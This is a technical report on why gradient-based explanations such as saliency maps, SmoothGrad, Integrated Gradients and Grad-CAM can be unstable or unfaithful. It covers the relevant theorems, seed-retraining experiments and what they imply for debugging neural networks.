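# The instability of gradient-based explanations and what it means for debugging AI models

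## What gradient-based explanations are and how they are used in debugging

Gradient-based explanations estimate why a machine-learning model produced a particular output. They use the model's derivatives, which measure how fast the output changes as another quantity changes, to score input features, components inside the model, or training examples. A score for an input feature or internal component is called an attribution. The most familiar form is the saliency map, a heat map of an image in which bright pixels have high attributions. Most of the standard methods date from 2013 to 2017 and were developed mainly for image classifiers, though researchers soon applied them to text, retinal scans and molecules.

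Engineers can use gradient-based explanations for debugging. If a classifier labels a photograph "bird" and the saliency map highlights the sky, an engineer might suspect that the model relies on the sky. But this clue is only as reliable as the map, which can change when the same network is retrained with a different random seed (the number that fixes the random choices in training), when a setting of the explanation method is altered, or when the image shifts by an amount too small to see. Some methods have the opposite problem and produce nearly the same map even after the model has broken.

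### From a derivative to a heat map

A neural network computes an output from an input through a long series of simple arithmetic steps. Training adjusts the numbers used in those steps, called weights, until the outputs are mostly right. For an image classifier, the input is a list of pixel values and the output is a score for each class. The gradient of a score is the list of its derivatives. Training uses gradients with respect to the weights, while a gradient-based explanation keeps the weights fixed and uses the gradient with respect to the input. This gives each pixel a number that measures how much the "dog" score, for example, would change per unit of brightness if that pixel became very slightly brighter. Backpropagation, which applies the chain rule backwards from the output, computes both kinds of gradient, and a basic map of these pixel numbers needs only one backward pass.

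Why should a slope count as an explanation? Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013), in *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, argued from the simplest case. In a linear model the score is S(x) = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + b, and the size of wᵢ is a fair measure of how much feature i matters. A deep network is nothing like linear overall, but in the immediate neighbourhood of one image a linear approximation fits it, and the coefficients of that approximation are the derivatives. This gives the input gradient:

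gᵢ(x) = ∂S(x)/∂xᵢ

For colour images, they used the largest absolute value across the red, green and blue channels. They also used the maps to draw boxes around objects in a 2013 localisation contest. Their error rate was 46.4%, against 29.9% for the winner, which had fuller supervision. So the maps contain information about where the object is, but this doesn't establish that they show what the network relied on.

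Raw input gradients look speckled, and a good deal of later work tries to repair them. The cheapest repair multiplies each derivative by the feature's own value:

gᵢ(x) × xᵢ

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just A Black Box*, describe gradient times input as a first-order estimate of how the output would change if the feature went to zero. The resulting maps are sharper, but some of the sharpness may come from the original photograph. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, point out that if black has the value 0, the map will never highlight a black ball on a white background, even when the network correctly recognises the ball.

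Their own repair starts from an observation about jitter. They moved an image along a path so short that its two ends look identical to a person, with the network classifying every point on the path correctly, and the derivatives for a single pixel still swung widely. If slopes fluctuate like that, an average over the neighbourhood should be more informative than the slope at one point. SmoothGrad is that average, taken over n noisy copies of the input:

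SGᵢ(x) = (1/n) × Σₖ gᵢ(x + εₖ)

Each εₖ is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Smilkov and colleagues suggest setting σ to 10% to 20% of the range of pixel values and saw little improvement beyond 50 copies. They judged the results by eye and note that the best noise level depends on the image.

Integrated Gradients, which Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017) introduced in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, replaces the single point with a path. The user picks a baseline x′, a reference input such as a black image that stands for "no signal". The method then sums the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the input:

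IGᵢ(x) = (xᵢ − x′ᵢ) × ∫₀¹ ∂S(x′ + α(x − x′))/∂xᵢ dα

The formula averages the slope for feature i along the path, then multiplies it by the total change in feature i. The attributions add up exactly to S(x) − S(x′), a property called completeness. In practice, a computer approximates the integral with a finite sum. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps were usually enough to come within 5%, although a translation model needed 100 to 1,000. They advise developers to check that the attributions add up to approximately S(x) − S(x′).

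Two other methods appear often in the literature. Guided Backpropagation, from *Striving for Simplicity* (2014), drops negative gradients as they pass back through the network and blocks the gradient at any unit that was inactive when the network processed the image. *Grad-CAM* (2016) stops at the last convolutional layer and adds together that layer's coarse feature maps, using weights derived from the gradients, to produce a blurry picture of the important regions. Attribution patching applies gradients in the same way to internal activations instead of inputs, and influence functions apply them to training examples.

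### When the slope is zero

A one-variable function from Sundararajan and colleagues is enough to make these methods disagree:

f(x) = 1 − max(0, 1 − x)

The function rises with slope 1 until x = 1, where it reaches 1, and is flat from then on. At x = 2 the output is 1, whereas at x = 0 it would have been 0. Since x is the only variable, it is in an ordinary sense responsible for all of the output.

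| Method at x = 2 | Attribution to x |
|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0 |
| Gradient times input | 2 × 0 = 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 0.2 | almost exactly 0 |
| SmoothGrad, σ = 1 | about 0.16 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 0 | 1 |
| Integrated Gradients, baseline 1 | 0 |

The input gradient is 0 because the function is flat at 2. This is called saturation, where a feature matters but small changes to it no longer affect the output. SmoothGrad with a little noise stays on the flat part. With σ = 1, about 16% of the noisy copies land below 1, where the slope is 1, so the average gradient rises to about 0.16. For Integrated Gradients from baseline 0, the slope is 1 over the first half of the path and 0 over the second half. Multiplying the average slope of ½ by the distance of 2 gives an attribution of 1. From baseline 1, the whole path is flat and the attribution is 0, which completeness also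 requires, since f(2) − f(1) = 0.

Every entry in the table is correct. The input gradient gives the effect of a tiny change, while Integrated Gradients divides up the difference from a chosen baseline, which is zero for baseline 1. The central claim of Sarpong and Commey's (2026) survey, *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, is that no attribution method is free of assumptions and that a map is meaningful only relative to choices such as the baseline and the path. An engineer who asks which features mattered therefore also needs to specify those choices.

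Saturation also affects trained networks. Shrikumar and colleagues trained a network on synthetic DNA sequences that were labeled positive only if they contained both of two patterns, GATA and CAGATG. On a correctly classified sequence, gradient times input missed GATA, while their own method, DeepLIFT, which compares each unit's activation with its activation on a reference input, identified both patterns. Someone debugging from the gradient map alone could have concluded that the network had learned only CAGATG.

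### What counts as a bug

Debugging an ordinary program usually means finding a faulty line of code. A trained network may have no such line, so "bug" has a broader meaning here. *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations* (Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues, 2020) defines a bug as any contamination of training or prediction that makes the model predict wrongly or learn associations that cause errors, and classifies bugs by where they enter the pipeline.

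Four problems that engineers hope a map will reveal matter most for the rest of this report. The first is a spurious signal, a feature that predicts the label in the training data but has no meaningful connection to the task. If every bird in the training photographs has blue sky behind it, the network can learn to rely on the sky, and the map should then highlight the sky. The second is mislabelled data. If some dogs are labelled "bird", the engineer hopes their maps will look strange enough to flag. The third is damaged weights, which can result from a coding error that resets part of the network to random numbers before use. The map ought to change visibly when this happens. The fourth is input unlike anything in the training data, for which a useful map would look different from the usual ones. A method could work well for one of these problems and be useless for another.

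In the original Integrated Gradients paper, Sundararajan and colleagues used the method to debug a network that predicts whether a molecule is active against a biological target. Several atoms received identical attributions despite having different neighbours, which should not happen if the network takes an atom's surroundings into account. This led them to inspect the architecture, and they found that it did not fully mix information between atoms and atom pairs, so atoms of the same type with the same numbers and types of bonds contributed identically. The paper also reports that a model for classifying questions used the name "charles" as a trigger for predicting a yes/no answer. It bases that diagnosis on the attributions; replacing the name with another and rerunning the model would test it directly.

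Explanation methods in general need such a check, because an odd-looking map can result from a fault in the model or in the method. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that every empirical test they could think of failed to separate the two. *Towards Benchmarking the Utility of Explanations for Model Debugging* (2021) suggests a more practical test, measuring how much a model's test performance improves when people use the explanations to correct a known bug. Another option is to plant bad examples in the training data and count how many the explanations help to recover. A map can be unstable in some respect and still do well on these tests.

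### Four things that can vary

Complaints that explanations are "unstable" lump together quite different experiments.

In some experiments, researchers retrain the same architecture on the same data with a different random seed and compare the two networks' maps for the same image. Differences between the maps are hard to interpret. The input gradient and Integrated Gradients depend only on the function a network computes, not on how its weights implement that function, so if these maps differ, the functions must differ too. But the functions may differ only in their slopes, in ways that don't change any prediction that matters.

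Others change the method's settings, such as the baseline, the noise level, the number of noisy copies, or the seed for SmoothGrad's noise. The model and the input stay fixed, so any change in the map comes from the method. In the example above, x received full credit with a baseline of 0 and none with a baseline of 1.

A further group changes the input. Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, call a network's interpretation fragile if, for a given image, one can construct another that looks the same to a person and gets the same predicted label but a substantially different map. This definition concerns what a deliberate search can find. It doesn't by itself establish how often ordinary camera noise would have the same effect, which is usually the relevant question for debugging, as opposed to security.

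Finally, researchers can break the model on purpose, for instance by replacing its learned weights with random ones, and check whether the map changes. This time it should change, and a map that stays the same is alarming because it can't depend much on the learned weights.

### Stability and faithfulness

Stability is how little an explanation changes under a change that should not matter. Faithfulness is how well it reflects what the model actually computes. An explanation can have either property without the other, so stability does not establish faithfulness. In the one-variable example, the input gradient at x = 2 is stable because it stays at 0 when x changes slightly, but it is wrong as an account of where the output came from. Near x = 1 the gradient is unstable, falling from 1 at x = 0.99 to 0 at x = 1.01 while the output barely changes, yet both values are exactly right about the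 local slope.

An explanation can be stable without reflecting the model. An edge detector that ignores the network would outline a dog the same way however often the network was retrained. An attribution map may also change because the model changed, in which case the change is informative. In *Robust Explainability*, Nielsen, Dera and colleagues (2021) want attributions to hold steady under small perturbations that leave the decision alone, but to change significantly when an attack alters the decision. Noise in a map may also be informative. Smilkov and colleagues present their case for smoothing as a conjecture, and acknowledge that the speckles in a raw gradient map might faithfully describe a network that relies on scattered pixels.

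Gradient-based explanations are hard to check because nobody has the true explanation to compare them against. In an example from the textbook chapter *Saliency Maps*, a standard image network labels a photograph of a dog behind a book "greyhound". The input gradient and SmoothGrad highlight the dog, along with some areas around the book, while Grad-CAM highlights only the book. Either the network relied on the book, which would be a bug, or Grad-CAM's explanation is wrong, and we can't tell which from the pictures alone.

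### Measuring how alike two maps are

Experiments on stability need a number for the similarity of two maps, and three measures dominate.

- SSIM, the structural similarity index, compares images by brightness, contrast and pattern, normally in small windows. A value of 1 means identical.
- Spearman rank correlation ignores the size of the scores and compares only their order. It is 1 for the same order, about 0 for unrelated orders and −1 for reversed ones.
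- Top-k overlap counts how many of the k highest-ranked features the two maps share.

These can give opposite verdicts. Take three maps of a six-pixel image, each with the same total:

| | Pixel 1 | Pixel 2 | Pixel 3 | Pixel 4 | Pixel 5 | Pixel 6 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Map A | 0.90 | 0.05 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.01 |
| Map B | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.04 | 0.05 |
| Map C | 0.20 | 0.19 | 0.18 | 0.17 | 0.16 | 0.15 |

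A and B look the same, with one bright pixel and five dim ones, and their SSIM is 0.997 when the six pixels are treated as a single window. But the five dim pixels are in reverse order of brightness, so the rank correlation is −0.14 and the maps share only one of their top three pixels. A and C have a rank correlation of 1 and the same top three pixels because their pixels are in the same order, although C is an almost uniform grey that looks nothing like A (SSIM about 0.08).

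The first pattern occurs in real data. Adebayo and colleagues compared the Integrated Gradients maps that two networks produced for small pictures of clothing, one network trained on clothing and the other on handwritten digits. The maps had an average SSIM of 0.69 and an average rank correlation of −0.003.

Which number to trust depends on what the map is for. *Local Explanation Methods for Deep Neural Networks Lack Sensitivity to Parameter Values* (2018) favours rank correlation because an explanation mainly conveys a ranking of the input's parts. That seems right when a program acts on the whole ranking, but less so for A and B, which disagree only on pixels with negligible scores. An engineer who looked only at the brightest spot would reach the same conclusion from either map. Ghorbani and colleagues add top-k overlap for settings where only the most important features matter, although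 the result still depends on k. A and B, for example, agree fully at k = 1.

Rank correlation can also come out too high when two maps share many zeros. *A Note about* (2018) shows that for random maps of 784 pixels, the size of a standard handwritten-digit image, the correlation rises above 0.8 when the same half of the pixels are zero in both, even though the remaining scores are unrelated. Integrated Gradients with a black baseline produces such zeros because it gives a score of zero to any pixel that is already black in the input. The note recommends ranking only the pixels that differ between baseline and input. Taking absolute values before ranking also needs care, since it merges evidence for a class with evidence against it.

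Low similarity scores can also mislead, especially when researchers deliberately damage a model to check that its attribution map changes. *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks* (2022) proves that, as long as the two attribution rankings do not tend to run in opposite directions, their expected rank correlation is lowest when they are unrelated. It also shows that SSIM has a similar sensitivity to random attributions. A method that produced only random noise would therefore score very well on this test, because its maps from before and after the damage would be unrelated.

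## What can be proved about gradients and predictions

Two classifiers can give the same label to every possible input and still have unrelated input gradients. The label depends only on whether a score is above or below a threshold, while the gradient depends on how the score changes with the input. Several theorems give precise versions of this and similar gaps between predictions and gradients. Most of them prove that a misleading explanation can exist, but not how often training produces one.

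### Same labels, unrelated gradients

Some classifiers compute a score h(x) and output its sign, +1 or −1. *Selective Ensembles for Consistent Predictions* (Black, Leino and Fredrikson, 2021) proves that, for any such classifier, there is a second one that agrees with it on every label but whose score has the same gradient as any chosen function g, except in a strip around the decision boundary (the points where the label changes). The strip can be as thin as one likes. The function g must be continuous, bounded above and below, and differentiable except where its pieces join, but it can be unrelated to the task.

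The proof builds the second classifier from g. It adds a constant large enough to keep g positive wherever the original label is +1, and subtracts one large enough to keep it negative wherever the label is −1. Adding or subtracting a constant doesn't change the gradient, so it is still that of g. Inside the strip, the proof then multiplies the result by a factor that falls to zero at the boundary, so that the positive and negative pieces meet.

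In one dimension, let h(x) = x and g(x) = sin(10x). Since g stays between −1 and 1, a shift of 2 is enough:

ĥ(x) = 2 + sin(10x) for x > 0.1

ĥ(x) = −2 + sin(10x) for x < −0.1

Between −0.1 and 0.1, the formula for x's side of zero is multiplied by 10|x|. Both classifiers label positive x as positive and negative x as negative.

| | x = 1 | x = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|
| Label from h and from ĥ | +1 | +1 |
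| Input gradient of h | 1 | 1 |
| Input gradient of ĥ | −8.4 | +8.4 |
| Integrated Gradients for h, baseline 0 | 1 | 1.2 |
| Integrated Gradients for ĥ, baseline 0 | 1.46 | 1.46 |

The gradients of ĥ are correct. Its score falls as x passes 1, reaches a low of about 1.00 near x = 1.1, and is rising again at x = 1.2. This fluctuation doesn't affect the label because the score never gets near zero. It barely changes the Integrated Gradients attribution, which for a single feature depends only on the scores at the two ends of the path.

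The construction is more worrying for debugging when there are two features. Let the label depend only on the sign of x₁, and let g = sin(x₂). Outside the strip, the new score is ±2 + sin(x₂), so its gradient is zero for x₁ and cos(x₂) for x₂. An engineer reading the gradient would dismiss the only feature that decides the label. Integrated Gradients does better here. With the same strip as before and a path from (0, 0) to (1, 1), it gives 2.05 to x₁ and 0.79 to x₂, because the path starts on the boundary and includes the part of the strip where the score rises steeply.

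The theorem preserves only the models' labels, not their scores. At x = 1 the scores are 1 and 1.46, which a standard logistic output would turn into probabilities of 73% and 81%. If two models gave the same probabilities throughout a neighbourhood, the derivatives of those probabilities would also have to match. Ordinary training also works on scores, and nothing in the usual objective rewards a network for adding a sine wave. Black and colleagues argue that the problem does occur in real models, because retrained networks of similar accuracy differ in which features matter most. This is evidence that gradients vary between training runs, which is a much weaker claim than that they can be arbitrary.

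### Adding the same function to every class score

A classifier with several classes usually computes one raw score per class, called a logit, and converts the logits z₁, z₂, … into probabilities with the softmax function:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

Adding the same function q(x) to every logit shifts each logit's gradient by the gradient of q but does not change the probabilities, because the factor exp(q(x)) appears in the softmax numerator and in every term of the denominator, so it cancels. Srinivas and Fleuret (2020), in *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability*, conclude that individual logits and their gradients are meaningless on their own, although a large share of saliency methods use them.

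Suppose the "dog" logit is x₁ and the "cat" logit is −x₁. The gradient of the dog logit is (1, 0), which correctly gives x₂ no weight. Adding 5x₂ to both logits changes that gradient to (1, 5), which makes x₂ look like the dominant feature. Integrated Gradients has the same problem when applied to the logit. From baseline (0, 0) to input (1, 1), its attributions also change from (1, 0) to (1, 5). Unlike the same-labels construction, this change preserves every probability at every input, so no test of the model's predictions could detect it.

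*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) shows that the trick works on a full-sized network, a modified version of the standard image classifier VGG19. Heat maps computed from the modified network's logits highlighted the upper left corner of the picture whatever the class, while those computed from its probabilities stayed the same as the original network's. This result required modifying the network on purpose. *Pre or Post-Softmax Scores in Gradient-based Attribution Methods, What is Best?* (2023) points out that two ordinary training runs could also differ in this way, but this too is only a claim about what is possible.

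This problem has a straightforward remedy, which is to differentiate something that the shift can't affect. The gradient of a probability is

∂pᵢ/∂x = pᵢ × (∂zᵢ/∂x − Σⱼ pⱼ ∂zⱼ/∂x)

and a term common to all the logits drops out of the bracket. The drawback is saturation. With two classes, the formula reduces to p(1 − p) times the gradient of the difference between the logits, so at 99% confidence the whole map shrinks to about a hundredth of that gradient. Using the difference itself, dog minus cat, avoids both the shift and the shrinking, although it answers a narrower question: why dog rather than cat?

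Although logit gradients can be anything, in practice they often trace the outline of the object. Srinivas and Fleuret hypothesise that this structure comes from a density model implicit in the network. A logit can be read as the logarithm of an unnormalised probability density over images of its class, so its gradient points towards images that are more typical of the class under that density. They tested this on small photographs from 100 classes by training networks so that the implicit density matched the real data more closely or less closely. A closer match made the gradients more structured and more explanatory, and a poorer match made them less so. The closer match also reduced accuracy from 78.0% to 72.2% in the main experiment.

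Srinivas and Fleuret conjecture, but have not proved, that ordinary training produces such a match by accident. If they are right, a clear saliency map of a dog may partly show what dog pictures look like, rather than what the network uses to tell dogs from cats. The conjecture also affects a popular check on saliency maps, in which researchers delete the highlighted pixels and measure the fall in the logit. If the conjecture holds, that fall measures how untypical the damaged picture has become. Srinivas and Fleuret therefore recommend measuring the change in probability or accuracy instead.

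### Duplicated features

Sometimes the data alone leave the gradient undetermined. Suppose two features are always equal, x₁ = x₂, and the target is their common value. The model

f(x) = a·x₁ + b·x₂

predicts perfectly whenever a + b = 1. The weights could be (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) or even (101, −100), and these weights are also the input gradient. Gradient times input and Integrated Gradients with a zero baseline just multiply each weight by the feature's value, so they inherit the same ambiguity.

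The data fix the rate at which the output changes when both features rise together, because a + b = 1. They don't determine a − b, which sets how fast the output changes when x₁ rises and x₂ falls by the same amount. *Fairwashing Explanations with Off-Manifold Detergent* (2020) generalises this. If the data lie on a surface inside a larger input space, a function with fixed values on the surface can have any derivatives in the directions perpendicular to it. Photographs probably leave many such derivatives undetermined, since neighbouring pixels are nearly identical.

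Because x₁ and x₂ are identical, gradient descent changes the weights a and b by the same amount at every step, so a − b keeps its initial value. If the random seed starts the weights at (0.3, −0.1), training ends at (0.7, 0.3). A start at (−0.2, 0.4) ends at (0.2, 0.8), which reverses the ranking of the two features. The same argument applies to the first layer of a fully connected deep network, where the weights from the two copies into each unit receive identical updates. The leftover difference is more visible when the initial weights are large relative to what the network learns. A penalty on squared weights removes it, since a and b then converge to the same value from any start.

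The sum of the two attributions is the same for every solution, so an engineer who knows which features are copies can score them as a group. The ambiguity can also be useful. Suppose x₁ is a lesion on a scan and x₂ is a hospital's tag that accompanied every lesion in the training data. Networks with weights (1, 0) and (0, 1) would have identical test scores at that hospital, but only the second would fail elsewhere. Their gradients differ because the networks rely on different features, which is what someone looking for a spurious signal would want to know.

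### Why a tiny change to the input can redirect the gradient

The results so far compare different models, but the gradient of a single model can also turn between two nearly identical inputs. In *Explanations can be manipulated and geometry is to blame*, Dombrowski, Alber and colleagues (2019) use geometry to analyze how far it can turn. The inputs that give the network the same output score form a surface, like a contour line on a map but in many more dimensions, and the gradient at any point is perpendicular to that surface. The gradient keeps its direction where the surface is flat, but where the surface bends sharply, a short step along it can turn the gradient a long way without changing the output.

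The standard activation function, ReLU, computes max(0, z). Its slope jumps from 0 to 1 at z = 0, and these jumps put kinks in the surface. Softplus is a rounded version:

softplus(z) = (1/β) × log(1 + exp(βz))

The parameter β sets how tight the corner is. With β = 100, the slope goes from 0.27 to 0.73 as z moves from −0.01 to 0.01. With β = 1, the same step changes the slope by only 0.005.

Let n(x) be the gradient rescaled to length 1, so that only its direction counts. For a softplus network and two nearby points p and p₀ on the same surface, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that

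‖n(p) − n(p₀)‖ ≤ |λ| × d(p, p₀) ≤ β × C × d(p, p₀)

Here λ is the greatest curvature of the surface in the area, d is the distance between the points measured along the surface, and C depends on the weights. The proof bounds the network's second derivatives by β times a quantity computed from the weights. Dividing by the length of the gradient bounds the curvature, and adding up the curvature along the path bounds the gradient's total turn. A smaller β therefore gives a smaller bound on how far the gradient can turn.

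However, this is only an upper bound, and usually a very high one. Two directions of length 1 can never be more than 2 apart, so the bound is informative only when the right-hand side is below 2. C contains products of the sizes of all the layers' weight matrices, and 16 layers with matrices of size 10 would contribute a factor of at least 10¹⁶. C also grows as the gradient gets shorter, so the guarantee is weakest where the network is close to saturation. For an actual ReLU network, β is infinite and the bound is uninformative. The theorem identifies sharp bends as a source of instability and explains why rounding them should help, but it can't guarantee that the map of a particular image is stable.

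Experiments in the same paper show that deep networks are curved enough for a deliberate search to manipulate their explanations. For each of six explanation methods, including the input gradient, Integrated Gradients and Guided Backpropagation, the researchers tried to give each of 100 random images the saliency map of a different image. The search adjusted the pixels to bring the map closer to its target while keeping the network's output roughly fixed. During the search, softplus replaced ReLU, because ReLU's second derivative is zero almost everywhere and gives the search no direction to follow. The researchers then ran the final images through the original ReLU network. In one case, a picture of a dog received the map of a cat after changes that were hardly visible. Every image kept its predicted class, and the output typically changed by around 0.001. The attack gave comparable results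 on three other architectures, but these results concern deliberate attacks rather than ordinary noise.

Computing the maps with softplus instead of ReLU, with β around 1, largely restored the originals. It also made new attacks harder for an attacker who knew about the smoothing. SmoothGrad had a similar effect but took 10 to 50 times as much computation. For a one-layer network, Dombrowski and colleagues prove that the two methods are equivalent if SmoothGrad's noise has a particular bell-shaped distribution. But the smoothed map shows the gradients of a network with different activations from the one in use. Dombrowski and colleagues also note that at small β the gradient maps start to resemble those of Guided Backpropagation and some other methods. Smoothing may therefore gain some of its stability by making the map less faithful to the network in use, and the bound has no term for this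 loss.

### When a complete attribution can't answer a local question

Integrated Gradients avoids some of these problems by averaging gradients along a path. It also satisfies completeness, which means that its attributions add up to the change in output from the baseline. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* that completeness doesn't help engineers predict how the model would respond to a small change in a feature, which they often want to know.

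The theorem covers every attribution method that is both complete and linear. If a method uses many baselines, completeness refers to the model's average output over them. A method is linear if, when a model is a sum of functions of single features, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. Integrated Gradients satisfies both conditions, as does SHAP, a widely used method that divides the output among features with a rule from game theory. Neither condition involves gradients, so the theorem isn't limited to gradient-based methods. It doesn't cover the plain input gradient, which isn't complete.

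Three one-variable models are enough to see the problem. The input is x = 1 and the baseline is 0.

| Model | Input gradient at 1 | Integrated Gradients |
|---|---|---|
| A: x everywhere | 1 | 1 |
| B: 3x up to 0.5, then 2 − x | −1 | 1 |
| C: 9x − 4 up to 0.5, then x | 1 | 5 |

Models A and B get the same attribution, but raising x slightly from 1 increases A's output and decreases B's. Models A and C are identical for every input above 0.5, but their attributions are 1 and 5. In both cases, the attribution depends on what the function does far away, near the baseline, which is irrelevant to a small change at x = 1.

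This result holds generally under two assumptions. First, the baseline must include values of the feature outside the neighbourhood in question. Second, the class of possible models must contain functions that behave in any specified way inside the neighbourhood and are piecewise linear outside it. Large enough ReLU networks meet the second condition when the specified behaviour is also piecewise linear. The first condition fails for a pixel that is already black when the baseline is black, but the zero that Integrated Gradients automatically gives such a pixel is no more informative.

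Under these assumptions, take any two local behaviours an engineer wants to tell apart, such as "the output responds to the watermark" and "it doesn't". For any rule that decides between them from the attribution alone,

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

where sensitivity is the guaranteed rate of detecting the response when it exists, and specificity is the guaranteed rate of correctly reporting that there is none. A coin flip achieves 0.5 for both, and no rule can offer a better trade-off. The proof follows the pattern of models A and B: for any pair of local behaviours, one can adjust the functions elsewhere until their attributions coincide. By contrast, Bilodeau and colleagues show that the input gradient always gets the question right if the neighbourhood is small enough.

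Both guaranteed rates are worst cases over every function the architecture could represent, including those that training would never find. Bilodeau and colleagues acknowledge this limitation and address it in two ways. First, they show that for a family of simple curves, a·xⁿ − x with a drawn at random, the sign of the attribution disagrees with the sign of the slope between a quarter and half of the time under a particular range of baselines. Second, they trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets, shifted individual features by up to 10% of their range, and compared the networks' actual responses with what the attributions implied. SHAP and Integrated Gradients were close to random guessing in almost all cases. Input gradients and SmoothGrad sometimes did much better on tabular data, but on images every method was comparable to guessing.

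The image result is striking, but it covers only single pixels, ten sampled per image. Engineers usually want to know about a patch of sky or a watermark, and a method that fails on single pixels might still identify the right patch. Another fair objection is that Integrated Gradients was designed to divide up the difference from a baseline, which is the same for models A and B. Bilodeau and colleagues object that people read it as an answer to the other question. They cite a study of cancer trials that took near-zero SHAP values to mean that an eligibility rule had no effect on the trial's results.

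Their alternative is to change the feature and rerun the model. For a watermark of ten pixels and a model whose output can't change faster than its input, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect whether the output changes by more than 1% when the watermark changes by 5%, with over 90% sensitivity and no false alarms. The number of runs needed for a guarantee grows exponentially with the number of features. An engineer who already suspects the watermark can erase it and check the output with one extra run, but without the guarantee.

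### Rankings of correlated features

In *The Attribution Impossibility*, a preprint from May 2026, independent researchers Caraker, Arnold and Rhoads turn the duplicated-feature problem into a theorem about rankings of features by overall importance. They ask for a ranking that is faithful, stable and complete. A faithful ranking puts feature j above feature k whenever a model's attributions do. A stable ranking is the same for every model that training might produce. They use "complete" to mean only that the ranking has no ties. They assume that for any two features in a correlated group, some models in the class rank the pair one way and some the other way.

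Given that assumption, the proof is short. The two earlier training runs ended with weights (0.7, 0.3) and (0.2, 0.8). A ranking without ties must put one feature first, so if the ranking is the same for both models, it contradicts one model's weights. The proof doesn't depend on gradients or any particular attribution method.

The preprint's proof was checked in Lean, a program that verifies mathematical arguments. This makes an error in the logic very unlikely, but it can't establish that trained networks satisfy the assumption. The preprint argues that randomly initialised training makes opposite rankings inevitable when features are correlated, but concedes that one step of this argument is informal. For neural networks, it claims the result only where training makes one feature in each group dominant. The result doesn't apply to the linear model with a penalty on squared weights, because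 every seed ends with equal weights and the two features tie. The surrounding text also warrants some caution, because it describes Bilodeau and colleagues as having proved that completeness and linearity can't coexist, whereas Integrated Gradients has both.

Caraker and colleagues recommend averaging the attributions of many retrained models, which gives a stable ranking with ties between interchangeable features. The average helps show which features matter for models of this kind. But debugging usually concerns one deployed network, and if that network relies on the hospital's tag instead of the lesion, averaging it with other models could hide the fault. For debugging, they suggest reporting the single model's attributions next to the average, with a warning that the ranking may change if the model is retrained.

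## Experiments that retrain the same network

The theorems don't establish how much the gradients of retrained networks usually differ. To measure this, researchers train networks with different random seeds and compare their gradient maps for the same input. The seed sets the initial weights and the order of the training examples. Neither is related to the task, so a map that depends heavily on the seed is a poor guide to the data.

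### Thirty networks of nearly equal accuracy

In *Initialization Noise in Image Gradients and Saliency Maps* (2023), Woerl, Disselhoff and Wand trained 30 copies of ResNet18, a standard image classifier, on Imagenette, a set of photographs from ten classes such as golf balls, churches and parachutes. The networks were almost equally good, with validation accuracies between 87.4% and 89.1%. For each validation image, the researchers computed all 30 input gradients. They then calculated the mean map μ, which averages each pixel's value over the networks, and the map σ, which gives each pixel's standard deviation. Their signal-to-noise ratio compares the overall sizes of the two:

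SNR = ‖μ‖ / ‖σ‖

Here ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of squares over all pixels. If four networks give a single pixel the values 3, −1, 2 and 0, the mean is 1, the standard deviation is 1.58, and the ratio of the mean to the standard deviation is 0.63.

For real input gradients, the average signal-to-noise ratio (SNR) was between 0.44 and 0.59, depending on the architecture and dataset. ResNet18 on Imagenette scored 0.59, so the noise was about 70% larger than the signal. If the noise is independent between networks, the cosine similarity between two networks' maps (1 for the same direction, 0 for unrelated ones) should be roughly SNR²/(1 + SNR²), or 0.26. By comparison, thirty unrelated maps centred on zero would have an SNR of about 0.18, because averaging a finite number of maps doesn't cancel them exactly.

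For one photograph of a golf ball, individual networks highlighted areas that barely overlapped. Woerl and colleagues hand-picked their examples for variability, so this is closer to a worst case than a typical one. They also found no correlation between an image's ratio and how well the networks classified it, so an engineer can't assume the map is more reproducible when the prediction is good.

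The fast training schedule used for the 30 networks is probably not to blame, since another 30 trained on a slower, more conventional schedule reached a signal-to-noise ratio of only 0.79. In a separate comparison, the ratio was 0.83 for networks with the same starting weights and 0.69 for networks with different ones. The starting weights therefore cause some of the variation, but noise still exceeds signal when the only remaining randomness occurs during training.

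Woerl and colleagues computed gradients of logits, which can differ even between networks that output identical probabilities. Some of the variation they measured may therefore be unrelated to the predictions. Repeating the experiment with the difference between two logits would show how much of the variation is unrelated.

### Depth, width and the choice of method

Woerl and colleagues trained small classifiers on Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, to see which features of a network make its gradients noisy. They varied the number of convolutional layers from one to four and the number of filters from 4 to 128, and trained 20 networks for each combination. Adding layers lowered the gradients' signal-to-noise ratio, while adding filters raised it roughly in proportion to the square root of their number, as one would expect if a wide network averages over many parallel paths.

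The largest drop came from adding nonlinear steps such as ReLU. Training a one-layer linear classifier is a convex problem, so every run moves towards the same minimum loss. Nonlinear networks can reach different solutions or amplify small numerical differences during training, and the experiment doesn't separate these two causes. Replacing ReLU with the smooth softplus function in one architecture, VGG19, still left a ratio of 0.59 on Imagenette. Smoothing the activations can protect a map against tiny changes to the input, but evidently doesn't make retrained networks agree. Larger modern models are usually both deeper and wider than these, so the trends don't show how noisy their gradients would be.

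The more elaborate explanation methods improved matters less than one might hope. The ranges cover three architectures and two datasets:

| Method | ResNet18 on Imagenette | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Input gradient | 0.59 | 0.44–0.59 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.70 | 0.58–0.74 |
| SmoothGrad applied to Integrated Gradients | 0.68 | 0.47–0.88 |
| DeepLIFT | 0.65 | 0.45–0.98 |
| SHAP | 0.39 | 0.25–0.42 |
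| Grad-CAM, intermediate layer | 1.17 | 0.61–1.25 |
| Grad-CAM, last layer | 2.36 | 0.82–3.17 |

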